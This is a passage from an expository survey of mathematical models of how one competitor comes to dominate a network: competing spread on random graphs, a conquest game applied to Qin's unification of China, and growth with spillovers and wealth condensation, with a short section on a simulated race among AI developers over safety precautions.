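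Haslegrave, Jordan and Yarrow (2025), in *Competing types in preferential attachment graphs with community structure*, divided the network into communities. Different communities can settle on different outcomes if the rule for choosing a colour has more than one stable outcome and the links between communities are weak enough. Under random copying, all communities end up with the same share of each colour if there are enough links between them.

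For two equal communities and the majority rule with three contacts, one can work out how weak the links must be. Let a fraction θ of each newcomer's links go to the other community. If red has a share z in one community and 1 − z in the other, a newcomer in the first finds that each contact is red with probability

$$u = (1-\theta)z + \theta(1-z),$$

and the shares stay constant when 3u² − 2u³ equals z. When 5 percent of links cross between the communities, red can settle at 99 percent in one and 1 percent in the other. At 10 percent the figures are 94 and 6. Once more than one link in eight crosses, a split of this kind is unstable, and both communities end up with the same colour. Below that level, each community can look like a near-monopoly while the two products divide the whole market equally.

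Kleineberg and Boguñá (2015), in *Competition between global and local online social networks*, simulated competition between an international social network and local ones in the 80 countries with the most internet users. Friendships across borders gave the international network an advantage. Depending on the conditions, the local networks died out, survived or took over completely. *Digital Ecology* (2014) presents a theory in which networks can coexist even without differences between communities. Identical networks compete for the same users, and any number of them can coexist or one can dominate.

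### Safe and unsafe conduct in a simulated AI race

Imitation also spreads behavior. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates up to 1,024 AI developers, each racing against its contacts in a network. A developer either always follows safety precautions, which costs money and time, or never does. Unsafe developers advance s times as fast, but with some probability a disaster wipes out everything they have gained. After each round of races, a randomly chosen developer compares its total payoff with that of a random contact and is likely to copy the contact's behavior if the contact did better.

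In one of their settings, the race is short, the prize is large, s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. The formulas then give these average payoffs per round:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 2 |
| Unsafe developer | 76 | 38 |

An actor does better by being unsafe whether its rival is safe or unsafe, although everyone would be better off if all were safe. In a mixed population with s = 1.5, this conflict exists and unsafe conduct spreads when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Square lattices gave almost the same result.

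Safe conduct was much more common on networks with hubs, especially where the hubs' contacts were also linked to one another. A developer's total payoff is the sum over all its races, so hubs earn the most and their contacts tend to copy them. This probably favours safe conduct because a safe hub with 20 contacts that have all copied it earns about 1,020 per round, whereas an unsafe hub in the same position earns about 765. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of contacts, the effect of the hubs almost disappeared. The result therefore depends on the assumption that a developer with more rivals earns more and that others imitate it for that reason.

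Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced some developers to always act safely, starting with the best connected. In short races, converting a few hubs greatly reduced unsafe behavior. In very long races, converting only the largest hub was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This happened even where the risk was so low that faster development would have been better for society.

The simulation measures how many developers behave unsafely, not whether one of them comes to dominate. Winning a race makes others more likely to copy the winner's conduct, but it brings the winner no new links, no greater speed in the next race and none of its rivals' business. No developer drops out, so even if safe conduct spreads to every developer, there are still as many developers as at the start. The hubs' position comes from the network that Cimpeanu and colleagues built before the first race.

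## Two rivals racing to occupy a fixed network

Suppose that users take whichever product reaches them first and keep it for good. Mathematicians call this model competing first passage percolation, after an older model of fluid seeping through porous material. The two products, type 1 and type 2, start at different nodes. As soon as a type occupies a node, it begins to spread along all of that node's links. The time to cross each link is random and exponentially distributed, with an average of $1/v_1$ for type 1 and $1/v_2$ for type 2, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two speeds. After crossing a link, a type permanently occupies the node at the other end if that node is still empty.

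If both types spread at the same speed, type 1 is three times as likely as type 2 to occupy an empty node with three type 1 neighbours and one type 2 neighbour. A type's size doesn't affect how fast it spreads along a link, so any returns to size have to come from the network.

### Why the variance of degrees matters

Most results concern the configuration model, a random network with prescribed degrees (numbers of links per node). Each node receives a number of link-ends drawn from a chosen distribution, and the link-ends are then paired at random. Everything except the degrees is left to chance, so the model isolates the effect of unequal degrees.

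A type that follows a random link is likely to arrive at a well-connected node. Suppose 90 percent of nodes have 2 links and 10 percent have 20. The 20-link nodes have 53 percent of all link-ends, so a random link leads to one of them 53 percent of the time. A newly occupied node has 10.5 further links on average, although the average degree is only 3.8. The average number of further links depends on the average squared degree, and hence on the variance. In a power law, the variance stays finite as the network grows if the tail exponent τ is above 3. If τ is below 3, the variance becomes infinite, and if τ is below 2, so does the average degree.

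The outcomes in a network of n nodes, as n grows, are as follows:

| Tail exponent | Equal speeds | Different speeds | What the loser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Both types keep a positive share | The faster type takes nearly everything | A number that grows with n, but more slowly than n |
| Between 2 and 3 | One type takes nearly everything | The same, and the slower type can win | A finite number of nodes |
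| Between 1 and 2 | One type takes nearly everything | The same, and the slower type can win | Its starting node |

### Without very large hubs

The first row of the table comes from *Competing first passage percolation on random graphs with finite variance degrees* (Ahlberg, Deijfen and Janson, 2017). At equal speeds, each type's final share is random and can take any value between 0 and 1. Early luck decides it, as in the Pólya urn. If every node has three links, each type starts with three outward links, and each capture uses up one and adds two. In the early stages, this exactly matches an urn that starts with three balls of each colour and gains one ball per draw. The urn gives a 21 percent chance that one type ends up with more than three quarters of the network, and a 2 percent chance that one type ends up with more than 90 percent.

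If the speeds differ, both types at first grow exponentially, but at different rates. By the time the faster one has grown from 1 node to about n, the slower one has about

$$n^{v_1/v_2}$$

nodes, where $v_1$ is the lower speed. Ahlberg and colleagues conjecture that this is the right order of magnitude for all networks with finite variance. For networks in which all nodes have the same degree, *Competing first passage percolation on random regular graphs* (2011) had already proved that the loser's size grows as a power of n. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives:

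| Advantage of the faster type | Loser's nodes out of 1 million | Out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 285,000 (28%) | about 152 million (15%) |
| 25% | about 63,000 (6%) | about 16 million (1.6%) |
| 100% | about 1,000 (0.1%) | about 32,000 (0.003%) |

A small advantage in speed thus leads to a takeover only in the limit as the network grows without bound. Lodewijks and Maitra (2024), in *Long-range competition on the torus*, worked out exactly how small the advantage must be for both types to keep a positive share. Their network has no hubs, and every node can reach every other at a rate that declines slowly with distance. Both types keep a positive share if the relative difference in speed is at most a constant times 1/ln n, where 1/ln n is 7 percent for a million nodes and 5 percent for a billion. The faster type has to be about ln n times as fast, or 14 times as fast in a network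 of a million nodes, to hold its rival to an average of about three nodes.

The starting position may also matter. Ahlberg and colleagues do not determine whether a slower type can keep a positive share if it starts at a hub and its rival starts at an ordinary node. The growth rates suggest that it can if the difference in speed is small. With τ = 3.5, the largest hub among a million nodes has about 250 links, while a 10 percent advantage in speed multiplies the faster type's relative size by only about 3.5 over the whole race.

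### Grids and encirclement

Olle Häggström and Robin Pemantle first studied this kind of race on an infinite grid, where every node has the same number of neighbours. Deijfen and Häggström (2007), in *The pleasures and pains of studying the two-type Richardson model*, explain that either type can surround the other whatever their speeds, because a short run of lucky early moves is enough. At equal speeds in two or more dimensions, there is also a positive probability of coexistence, which means that both types grow forever.

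The case of unequal speeds in two dimensions stayed open for almost thirty years, until *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model when one side is stronger* (Amir, Elboim and Kozma, 2026) proved that one of the types always ends up enclosed. The hardest possibility to exclude was that the slower type almost surrounds the faster one but leaves it a narrow, winding tunnel, so that the faster type keeps losing time on the detour. The proof shows that this cannot last, because the faster type's progress varies randomly. If the tunnel stays narrower than about $T^{1/4}$ up to a late time $T$, the slower type closes it, and if it ever becomes much wider, the faster type escapes and surrounds its rival. One step uses a theorem, announced by OpenAI in October 2026, that the region covered by a single type approaches a strictly convex shape. The question is still open in three or more dimensions,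 where the faster type may have many branches instead of one tunnel.

On a grid, one type takes over when it blocks every route by which its rival could expand. Increasing returns play no part in this. A type that covers an area x has a boundary of length about √x, so its area grows with a returns exponent β of only one half, which is too low for growth alone to produce a takeover.

### How hubs produce a winner

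Deijfen and van der Hofstad (2016) proved in *The winner takes it all* that, for τ between 2 and 3, one type occupies all but a finite number of nodes, meaning that the loser's typical total does not increase with the size of the network. The loser has a positive probability of never leaving its starting node. Either type can win, whatever the ratio of their speeds.

The reason is the one that Oliveira's clocks gave for two products. If a type with speed v has $S_m$ links leading outwards after m captures, its average waiting times add up to about

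$$\frac{1}{v}\left(\frac{1}{S_1}+\frac{1}{S_2}+\frac{1}{S_3}+\dots\right).$$

With finite variance, $S_m$ grows in proportion to m and the sum is infinite. With τ between 2 and 3, a few captured hubs supply most of the outward links, and $S_m$ grows roughly as

$$m^{1/(\tau-2)}.$$

The exponent 1/(τ − 2) takes the place of the returns exponent β. It is above 1 (at τ = 2.5, it equals 2), so the sum is finite. In an infinite network, the type would reach infinitely many nodes in a finite time, which mathematicians call explosion.

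van der Hofstad (2023), in *Universal 'winner-takes-it-all' phenomenon in scale-free random graphs*, gives a more general proof, which in outline runs as follows:

1. The types start far apart and at first spread independently. Each has its own random explosion time.
2. The two explosion times differ with probability one. Doubling a type's speed halves its explosion time, but good luck in the first few captures can outweigh this, which is how the slower type can win.
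3. When the earlier explosion comes, the type concerned has reached the hubs, while its rival still has only a handful of nodes. For a short while afterwards, the rival probably makes no capture at all.
4. In that short interval the leader takes a positive fraction of the whole network, and it reaches well-connected nodes soonest. Once it holds a fraction δ of all nodes, the chance that a given node with k links is still free is at most $e^{-\delta k/c}$, where c is the average degree. With c = 4 and δ = 10 percent, this is 8 percent for a node with 100 links and about 1 in 70 billion for a node with 1,000.
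5. The nodes that are left have degrees with finite variance. The rival can therefore no longer explode, and its growth is at most exponential.
6. The leader takes the rest almost as if it had no competitor. After its explosion, the time it needs to cover half of the network does not depend on n, so the rival has time for only a few more captures.

Starting from more nodes helps a type but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Deijfen and van der Hofstad's analysis implies that when both types start from many random nodes, having $a$ times as many starting nodes has the same effect as spreading $a^{3-\tau}$ times as fast. At τ = 2.5, for example, a type that spreads half as fast as its rival but starts from four times as many nodes competes with it evenly.

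When τ is between 1 and 2, the race is shorter still. A few giant nodes have a large fraction of all link-ends, and ordinary nodes are linked only to them. Deijfen, van der Hofstad and Sfragara (2022), in *The winner takes it all but one*, proved that whichever type makes the first capture wins everything except the other's starting node. That capture is a giant, and so many parallel links join the giants that the type reaches all of them almost at once. If type 1 starts with $k_1$ links and type 2 with $k_2$, type 1 wins with probability

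$$\frac{v_1k_1}{v_1k_1+v_2k_2}.$$

A type half as fast as its rival wins a third of the time if both start with equally many links, and 71 percent of the time if it starts with ten links and the rival with two. The result still holds when parallel links are merged into one, because two giants still have a vast number of neighbours in common. It also doesn't require giants of extreme size, since the proof works for nearly every cap on degrees that rises as a power of n.

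### Which spreading times allow an upset

The exponential distribution allows a type to cross a link in almost no time. Van der Hofstad allows any continuous distribution instead, possibly a different one for each type, as long as at least one type would explode. Either type can win if both would explode, but if only one would, it always wins.

A minimum crossing time rules out explosion, because a type can take only a limited number of steps in any period. Baroni, van der Hofstad and Komjáthy (2014), in *Fixed speed competition on the configuration model with infinite variance degrees*, studied the extreme case in which each type has its own fixed crossing time for every link. With τ between 2 and 3, the faster type always wins. The loser's total grows with the network, but more slowly than any power of n. Later work found that types with equal fixed speeds can coexist, depending on where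 they start, although Baroni and colleagues had expected a single winner.

So hubs are enough to make one type dominate when speeds differ, but the slower type can win only if a lucky type can spread almost instantly. If adopting a product always takes at least a month of installation and training, the theorem about upsets does not apply. When times vary but are too slow to explode, van der Hofstad believes the faster type wins, and the case of equal speeds is unresolved.

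### How far the conclusions carry over

Researchers dispute whether real networks have tails as heavy as these theorems require, as the evidence on power laws showed. Even where τ is below 3, a real network may be too small for explosion to be visible. At τ = 2.9, the exponent 1/(τ − 2) is only 1.11. By the sum above, a type would still have about a fifth of its expected time to explosion left after a million captures, so its rival would have plenty of time to grow. At τ = 2.5, less than a millionth would be left. The claim that the loser keeps only a handful of nodes is therefore much more plausible for networks with τ well below 3.

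Permanent occupation is another strong assumption. *Coexistence of Species in a Competition Model on Random Geometric Graphs* (Coletti and de Lima, 2025) lets occupied nodes switch type. Its nodes are scattered at random in space and linked if they are close together. Each node switches at a rate equal to the number of its neighbours of the other type. At equal speeds, both types survive forever with positive probability, but a type counts as surviving even if it has just one node. The result also requires an infinite network. In a finite one, switching would continue after every node was occupied, and one type would eventually occupy them all, as under random copying. The proof relies on the occupied region growing as a nearly perfect ball, which does not happen in a network with explosive hubs, so it leaves open whether the loser of a hub-driven race could recover by switching nodes back.

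If new nodes keep arriving after the race, the result depends on how they choose a type. If each newcomer copied one random contact, the loser's expected share would stay close to zero, where the race left it. But if newcomers sometimes chose a type that none of their contacts had, the loser would regain a positive share, as in the model of Antunović and colleagues.

None of these races includes defences, which would especially affect the explosion argument because it depends on capturing hubs early. In the race, a rival captures a hub with 10,000 links as soon as it reaches the hub from one neighbour. If the hub switched only after a tenth of its contacts had, as under the threshold rule for adoption, the rival would first need to capture 1,000 of its neighbours, and hubs would be among the last nodes captured instead of the first.

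Limiting how fast hubs can pass a product on would have a similar effect. In the model, a hub with 10,000 links can spread a product along all of them at once. If every node could serve only a fixed number of neighbours per week, a type could expand at a rate at most proportional to its number of nodes. The sum of waiting times would then be infinite for any τ, and no type would explode. The proof of a near-total takeover would fail, though the faster type might still win in the end.

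## Conquest, where the winner takes the loser's resources

A state that conquers another takes over its land, taxes and soldiers and can use them in the next war, whereas two products racing over a fixed network can each occupy only empty nodes. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2021), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, modelled the feedback from conquest as a game and compared its results with the rise of the first Chinese empire.

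### The game and the conflict exponent

Each node is a kingdom with its own ruler and some resources. A link means that two kingdoms can attack each other, usually because they share a border, though ships or aircraft can also link distant places. The 2019 revision of the working paper sets out the rules:

1. A random draw picks a ruler, who either chooses peace or attacks a neighbour with all available resources.
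2. The winner takes the loser's whole kingdom, including its resources and its links to further kingdoms. The loser leaves the game.
3. A victorious attacker may attack again, and can continue until defeated or until no opponents are left.
4. If the ruler chooses peace, another draw picks one of the others. The game ends when all remaining rulers choose peace or only one is left.

Rulers look ahead, and each tries to maximise the resources they can expect to hold at the end. If a ruler with resources x fights one with resources y, the first wins with probability

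$$p(x,y)=\frac{x^{\gamma}}{x^{\gamma}+y^{\gamma}},$$

where γ is the conflict exponent. At γ = 0 every fight is a coin toss, and as γ rises the stronger side becomes more certain to win. The winner ends up with x + y, so a fight between resources of 2 and 1 has these expected results:

| γ | Stronger side's chance of winning | What it expects to hold (starts with 2) | What the weaker side expects (starts with 1) |
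|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 67% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 94% | 2.82 | 0.18 |

At γ = 0.5 the stronger side still wins more than half the time, but it risks 2 to gain 1, so on average it loses resources by fighting. When any two unequal rulers fight, the stronger gains on average if γ is above 1, and the weaker gains if γ is below 1.

### Why everyone fights when γ is above 1

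Suppose three rulers with resources 4, 2 and 1 can all attack one another, and γ is 2. If the strongest attacks the ruler with 1 and then the ruler with 2, the chance of winning both fights is

$$\frac{16}{17}\times\frac{25}{29}\approx 81\%.$$

If the strongest waits while the other two fight, the survivor will have their combined resources of 3, and the strongest will have only a 64 percent chance of beating it. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that attacking rivals one after another is better than facing them merged whenever γ is above 1, and that it is best to start with the weakest if all are within reach.

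The richest ruler can therefore always gain by fighting to the end. This ruler starts out larger than every opponent and grows with each victory, so every fight raises the ruler's expected resources.

The weakest ruler would prefer peace, but somebody will attack sooner or later, so they do better to attack first than to wait, even though they will very likely lose. In the example, the weakest ruler has a 7 percent chance of winning everything if they attack the ruler with 2 and then the ruler with 4. Their chance falls to 5 percent if the strongest ruler attacks first, and to 3 percent if the weakest stays out until the other two have fought.

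This leads to the main theorem, which applies when γ is above 1. While three or more rulers remain, each attacks as soon as the draw allows it. When only two remain, at least one attacks the other. In a connected network, however sparse, one ruler therefore ends up with everything. If the network is divided, rulers cannot leave their own part, so each part ends with one ruler.

Takeover is certain, but who achieves it is not. Working through every order of moves in the example gives these chances:

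| Starting resources | Share of the total | Chance of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 70% |
| 2 | 29% | 24% |
| 1 | 14% | 6% |

If γ were exactly 1 and the rulers fought to the end, the two columns would be equal, just as a product's chance of fixation under random copying equals its starting share.

### Position and weak neighbours

A ruler's place in the network can matter more than their resources. Dziubiński and colleagues call a ruler strong if they can attack all the others in some order and have more resources than each opponent when they fight. Take six kingdoms in a chain, with resources 2, 3, 4, 8, 7 and 9. The ruler with 3 can defeat the ruler with 2 to reach 5, then the ruler with 4 to reach 9, which is enough to defeat the ruler with 8 and then the rest. The ruler with 7 isn't strong, because both neighbours have more resources. As γ grows, the first strong ruler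 to move almost always wins, so the chance that the ruler with 7 takes everything tends to zero, while the ruler with 3 keeps a chance of at least one in six.

Extra links allow more orders of attack, so they can turn weak rulers into strong ones. In an example with ten kingdoms, four rulers are weak when the network is a tree with nine links, but only two when every kingdom borders every other.

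Strong rulers also differ in their prospects. Suppose there are two, and the first has ten weak neighbours that the second can reach only through the first. Suppose also that γ is large and that absorbing these neighbours would make the first ruler too large for the second to beat. The formulas in the paper give the first ruler about a 51 percent chance of taking everything if the ten are not linked to one another, and about 88 percent if they are all linked to one another. Links raise the chance because the weak neighbours also attack when their turn comes, and one of them will often conquer the other nine, then attack the strong ruler and lose all ten kingdoms at once.

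### Peace when γ is below 1

When γ is below 1, the weaker side gains from a fight, but it gains more by waiting until its opponents have merged into a bigger prize. This makes peace possible. Dziubiński and colleagues construct networks of four or more kingdoms in which nobody ever attacks, and others in which some fighting is followed by lasting peace. The rulers hold back because they fear escalation: the first fight would set off a war to the finish, and whoever started it would have to fight in every round.

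Peace is more likely when rulers have similar resources. In calculations for thousands of random networks with ten rulers, peace became rarer as the gap between the richest and poorest kingdoms widened, both at γ = 0.05 and at γ = 0.8. If one ruler is rich enough, all the others want that ruler's resources, and the rulers fight until only one is left.

This peace depends on rulers losing everything after a single defeat. In another version of the game, a victorious attacker captures one node, and a defeated attacker loses the node it attacked from. Small territories may then change hands for a long time, but a large ruler is harder to eliminate. Waiting for rivals to merge is also less attractive, because conquering the merged kingdom takes many victories. In this version, one ruler ends up with everything whether γ is above or below 1. The proof covers two rulers on any connected network,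 but it covers three or more only where every kingdom borders every other.

It is unclear whether γ is above or below 1 in real wars. The 2020 revision cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost, which would put γ at perhaps 4 or more. But the revision reports that a search for clear empirical evidence on the formula found none. It notes that other models of contests have tended to assume a γ of at most 1, but for the mathematical reason that a model in which resources are costly may have no equilibrium at higher values.

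### The rise of Qin

The case study concerns the Warring States period in China, from 475 to 221 BC. Seven kingdoms fought almost without pause, and for more than a century none of the major ones disappeared. After 360 BC the minister Shang Yang reformed the western kingdom of Qin, registering all adult men for taxes and military service. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin, with an army of about 800,000, took the other six:

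| Kingdom | Estimated army | Year of conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Han | 300,000 | 230 BC |
| Wei | 400,000 | 225 BC |
| Chu | 800,000 | 223 BC |
| Zhao | 500,000 | 222 BC |
| Yan | 300,000 | 222 BC |
| Qi | 600,000 | 221 BC |

If army size measures resources and Qin absorbed each army it defeated, the formula gives Qin about a 55 percent chance of winning all six wars in this order at γ = 2, and 89 percent at γ = 4. Conquest also accelerated suddenly after centuries of indecisive war, which looks like the game's later stages.

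Other parts of Qin's conquest fit the model less well. Dziubiński and colleagues see a tendency to attack the weak first, but Chu, the largest opponent, fell third, and Yan, which was as small as Han, fell near the end. They acknowledge that Qin preferred to attack nearby states and befriend distant ones, so distance may explain the order as well as weakness does. Qin's first invasion of Chu, with 200,000 men, failed, which would have eliminated Qin in the basic game, but it returned the next year with 600,000. The long stalemate before 360 BC also fits gradual capture better than the basic game. Qin's decisive gain in strength came from reform at home, whereas rulers in the game can grow only by conquest.

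Dziubiński and colleagues attribute the empire's borders to forests, deserts, the Tibetan Plateau and the Pacific, which cut China off from the rest of the network. This explanation is plausible, but the test would be stronger if someone had decided which links were missing before looking at where the conquests stopped.

### Alliances and the costs of war

Qin had only about 22 percent of the seven kingdoms' soldiers. The other six together had 2.9 million men, which should have been enough to stop it, but in the basic game each victim fights alone.

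The 2020 revision lets the other rulers pool their resources against an attacker. If any of them may join and γ is large, one ruler can take over only by starting with more than half of all resources. Geography can weaken this protection. Suppose eleven kingdoms form a chain, and allies must be connected without passing through the attacker's territory. The middle kingdom has 6 units and the others have 1 each. Its ruler holds only 37.5 percent of the total but can defeat either side, because each side can raise only 5 units. These are worked cases rather than a general theory, and they assume that allies keep their promises, which Qin's success suggests is often the harder problem.

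War also destroys resources. If each fight destroys a fraction δ of what both sides have, a ruler with 2 units who attacks one with 1 at γ = 2 can expect to gain only if δ is below one sixth. For a given δ, the stronger ruler doesn't attack very small neighbours, because the spoils don't cover the losses, or nearly equal ones, because victory is too uncertain. A small kingdom can therefore act as a buffer between two large ones. In one example, kingdoms with 10 and 9 units lie on either side of a small one, γ is 16 and each war destroys 20 percent. If the small kingdom has less than 1.79 units, nobody attacks. If the two large ones shared a border, the stronger would attack at once and could expect to hold about 12.8 units.

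The main theorem still holds if losses are small enough, and peace is permanent if they are large enough. In between, higher losses can encourage war, because an attacker no longer has to fear that one fight will lead to many. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds, in a different game, that the probability of conflict does not always fall as its cost rises.

### Defence and linked battlefields

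The formula treats attacker and defender alike, although walls, mountains or nuclear weapons may favour the defender. A short calculation gives an idea of the effect. If such advantages multiply the defender's term $y^\gamma$ by d, a single attack pays only when

$$\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{\gamma-1} > d.$$

With d = 3, the attacker must be more than three times as large as the defender at γ = 2, and more than nine times as large at γ = 1.5. A modest defensive advantage can therefore prevent most attacks unless γ is well above 1. The same applies to coercion short of war, such as cutting off a rival's supplies. The game also leaves out this kind of coercion.

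A defender may also be able to move forces between fronts. In *Interconnected Contests*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2025) study two players who compete on several battlefields at once. Effort is costly, and each player has a separate network through which effort on one battlefield also counts on linked ones. Suppose there are seven battlefields, costs are equal, γ is 1, and one player's network is a star while the other's is a ring. A unit of effort at the centre of the star counts on all seven battlefields, while a unit anywhere in the ring counts on three. The player with the star therefore wins each battlefield with probability 7/10, although both players spend the same in total and the ring has more links.

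If both players have the same network, its shape does not affect their chances, which depend only on their costs. When players can choose their networks for free, both choose ones in which all their effort counts on every battlefield, and again only costs matter. An advantage of position may therefore last only as long as the rival cannot copy it, which qualifies the conquest game's emphasis on position. But in this game, unlike the conquest game, the loser of a battlefield hands over no resources, and the results require γ to be at most 1, the range in which conquest is least certain.

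### Holding an empire together

In the conquest game, history stops once one ruler has everything. Real empires have to govern what they have taken. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, describe an empire's territory x by

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1-e^{\alpha t}\right),$$

where r sets the speed of expansion and t is the number of years since the peak (negative before it). The exponential term stands for the burden of administration and coordination, which grows at the rate α. Before the peak the burden is too small to stop expansion, and afterwards the empire shrinks.

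Roman and colleagues fitted this curve to fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7 percent a year. That is reasonably close to the growth of Britain's Colonial Service, whose staff rose from roughly 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954, or between 5 and 6 percent a year.

The curve describes rise and decline well, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The burden in the equation depends on time alone, so a small empire would decline on the same schedule as a large one with the same α. Roman and colleagues also chose empires that had fallen, and they removed some abrupt losses from the data before fitting, including Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822. Four of the fourteen empires, among them Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, collapsed in wars against coalitions of other powers. Their curves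 have the same shape as the others', so we can't tell from the shape whether an empire became too burdensome to govern or its rivals defeated it.

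## Actors that grow while ideas and goods flow between them

Firms and countries, unlike the rulers in the conquest game, often grow side by side, and each benefits from what the others discover or make. Economists call this benefit a spillover. Spillovers work against dominance because the further an actor falls behind, the more it can gain from the leader relative to its own size. Whether they are enough to keep the leader from pulling away depends on who receives them and on whether they flow faster when the leader grows faster.

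### Equal growth on a connected network

Let each actor i grow at its own rate $g_i$ and also gain an amount proportional to the size of every actor it learns from:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = g_i\,x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the strength of the spillover from j to i. Without spillovers this is growth with β = 1, and the actor with the highest $g_i$ would take over.

If the network is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of spillovers leads from every actor to every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that all the actors end up growing at the same rate. This rate is the leading eigenvalue of the matrix with the $g_i$ on the diagonal and the $s_{ij}$ elsewhere. The long-run shares are the entries of the matching eigenvector, the only set of positive shares that further growth leaves unchanged. The starting sizes do not affect these shares.

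For example, A grows by 10 percent a year on its own and B by 4 percent, and each also gains 2 percent of the other's size:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.10 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

The leading eigenvalue is 0.106, and the eigenvector gives A 77 percent of the total and B 23 percent.

| Years | A's share, equal start | A's share, starting from 1% | A's share without spillovers, equal start |
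|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 25 | 71% | 50% | 82% |
| 50 | 76% | 71% | 95% |
| 100 | 77% | 77% | 99.8% |

B grows as fast as A because A is larger. Once A is 3.3 times B's size, 2 percent of A adds 6.6 percent to B each year, and B grows by 10.6 percent in total. B's contribution adds only 0.6 percent to A, which brings A's growth to 10.6 percent as well.

Equal growth rates don't imply similar sizes, however. If the spillovers were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, A would end up with 97 percent of the total. If they were 10 percent, A would end up with 57 percent.

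The outcome also depends on the direction of the links. If A kept learning from B but stopped B from learning from A, B would fall back to 4 percent growth and A's share would tend to 100 percent. A's own long-run growth would also fall, from 10.6 to 10 percent. If instead ideas flowed only from A to B, A would end up with 75 percent, slightly less than before.

### When returns to size are above 1

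With a returns exponent above 1, A can take over even if every link stays in place. A's own growth rate rises as A gets larger, while B still gains 2 percent of A's size each year. When A is growing by 100 percent a year, B can match that rate through spillovers only if A is about 50 times as large as B. When A is growing by 1,000 percent a year, it must be about 500 times as large. This ratio keeps rising with A's growth rate, so A's share tends to 100 percent.

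This assumes that ideas reach B at a fixed pace. Suppose instead that each actor can put a fraction φ of its rival's knowledge to work as productively as its own:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (x+\varphi y)^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (y+\varphi x)^{\beta}.$$

Spillovers then accelerate along with growth. A short calculation shows that the two actors' shares even out, despite the increasing returns, if

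$$\varphi > \frac{\beta-1}{\beta+1}.$$

The threshold is 20 percent at β = 1.5 and 33 percent at β = 2. Below it, the larger actor stays ahead, but its share stops short of 100 percent as long as φ is above zero. At β = 1.5 the results are:

| Fraction of the rival's knowledge that is usable (φ) | Larger actor's long-run share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 15% | 84% |
| More than 20% | 50% |

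So when returns are increasing and some knowledge leaks, the outcome still depends on how much leaks and on whether the followers can use it faster as the leader speeds up.

### Random returns and wealth condensation

Actors with equal prospects can also drift apart through luck. Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, combined random returns with exchange. The wealth of agent i changes as

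$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = \eta_i W_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\left(J_{ij}W_j - J_{ji}W_i\right).$$

The first term is the return on investments, where $\eta_i$ fluctuates randomly over time with the same mean and variance 2σ² for every agent. The sum adds what every other agent j spends on i's products and subtracts what i spends on j's.

If everyone trades equally with everyone else at a total rate J, the exchange terms reduce to J times the difference between average wealth and $W_i$. Trade therefore pulls each agent towards the average, while luck pushes agents apart. Measured against the average, the logarithm of a rich agent's wealth falls by J + σ² a year and fluctuates with variance 2σ². (The extra σ² is there because volatile returns raise the average more than the typical result.) For a random walk with this drift, large values become rarer exponentially, and the fraction of agents with more than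 w times the average wealth falls as w to the power −μ, where

$$\mu = 1 + \frac{J}{\sigma^2}.$$

The tail exponent τ of this distribution is μ + 1, which is always above 2, so the richest agent's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest a σ of about 10 percent for yearly returns. If agents then spend 1 percent of their wealth on one another each year, μ is 2, and the richest of a million agents holds roughly 0.1 percent of the total. The rich and the poor also change places over about a century.

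The result changes when each agent has only a few trading partners. In simulations with four partners on average, Bouchaud and Mézard found that μ drops below 1 when J/σ² is less than about 0.3. A few agents then hold a positive fraction of all wealth, however large the population. The expected Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1 − μ on a scale from 0 to 1, so at μ = 0.5 wealth is on average as concentrated as if two agents each owned half. In *Power-law exponent of the Bouchaud-Mézard model on regular random network*, Ichinomiya (2013) later confirmed by calculation that this condensation can occur on a random network where all agents have the same number of partners.

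Money reaches an agent by many routes through the network, and the luck of the agents along each route multiplies it. An agent's wealth is the sum of what arrives by all these routes. When everyone trades with everyone, a lucky agent's gains spread over the whole population at once. On a sparse network they stay in the neighbourhood for a while and can multiply again, so a few exceptionally lucky routes may account for most of the sum. On a chain or a flat grid, wealth always condenses in the hands of a few agents if the population is large enough. If agents keep changing partners very quickly, it does not condense.

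The literature is less clear on whether a finite population can avoid condensation. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) cites a 2009 result by Medo that any finite population eventually condenses, even if everyone trades with everyone. In *On absence of steady state in the Bouchaud-Mézard network model*, Liu and Serota (2017) simulated 2,048 economies of 8,192 agents and found that average wealth drifted further apart between economies, but the distribution within each economy kept its shape around the current average. Their finding seems to describe wealth shares better, because trade always passes some of the others' wealth to the poorest agent.

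The 2023 review also reports an objection by Scafetta and colleagues that exchange in the model constantly moves wealth from rich to poor, whereas a purchase at a fair price moves none. The comparison with ideas is also limited, because a buyer gives up the money but a teacher keeps the knowledge. Still, both kinds of flow hold actors together better when each actor is directly connected to many others.

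### The debate over local growth

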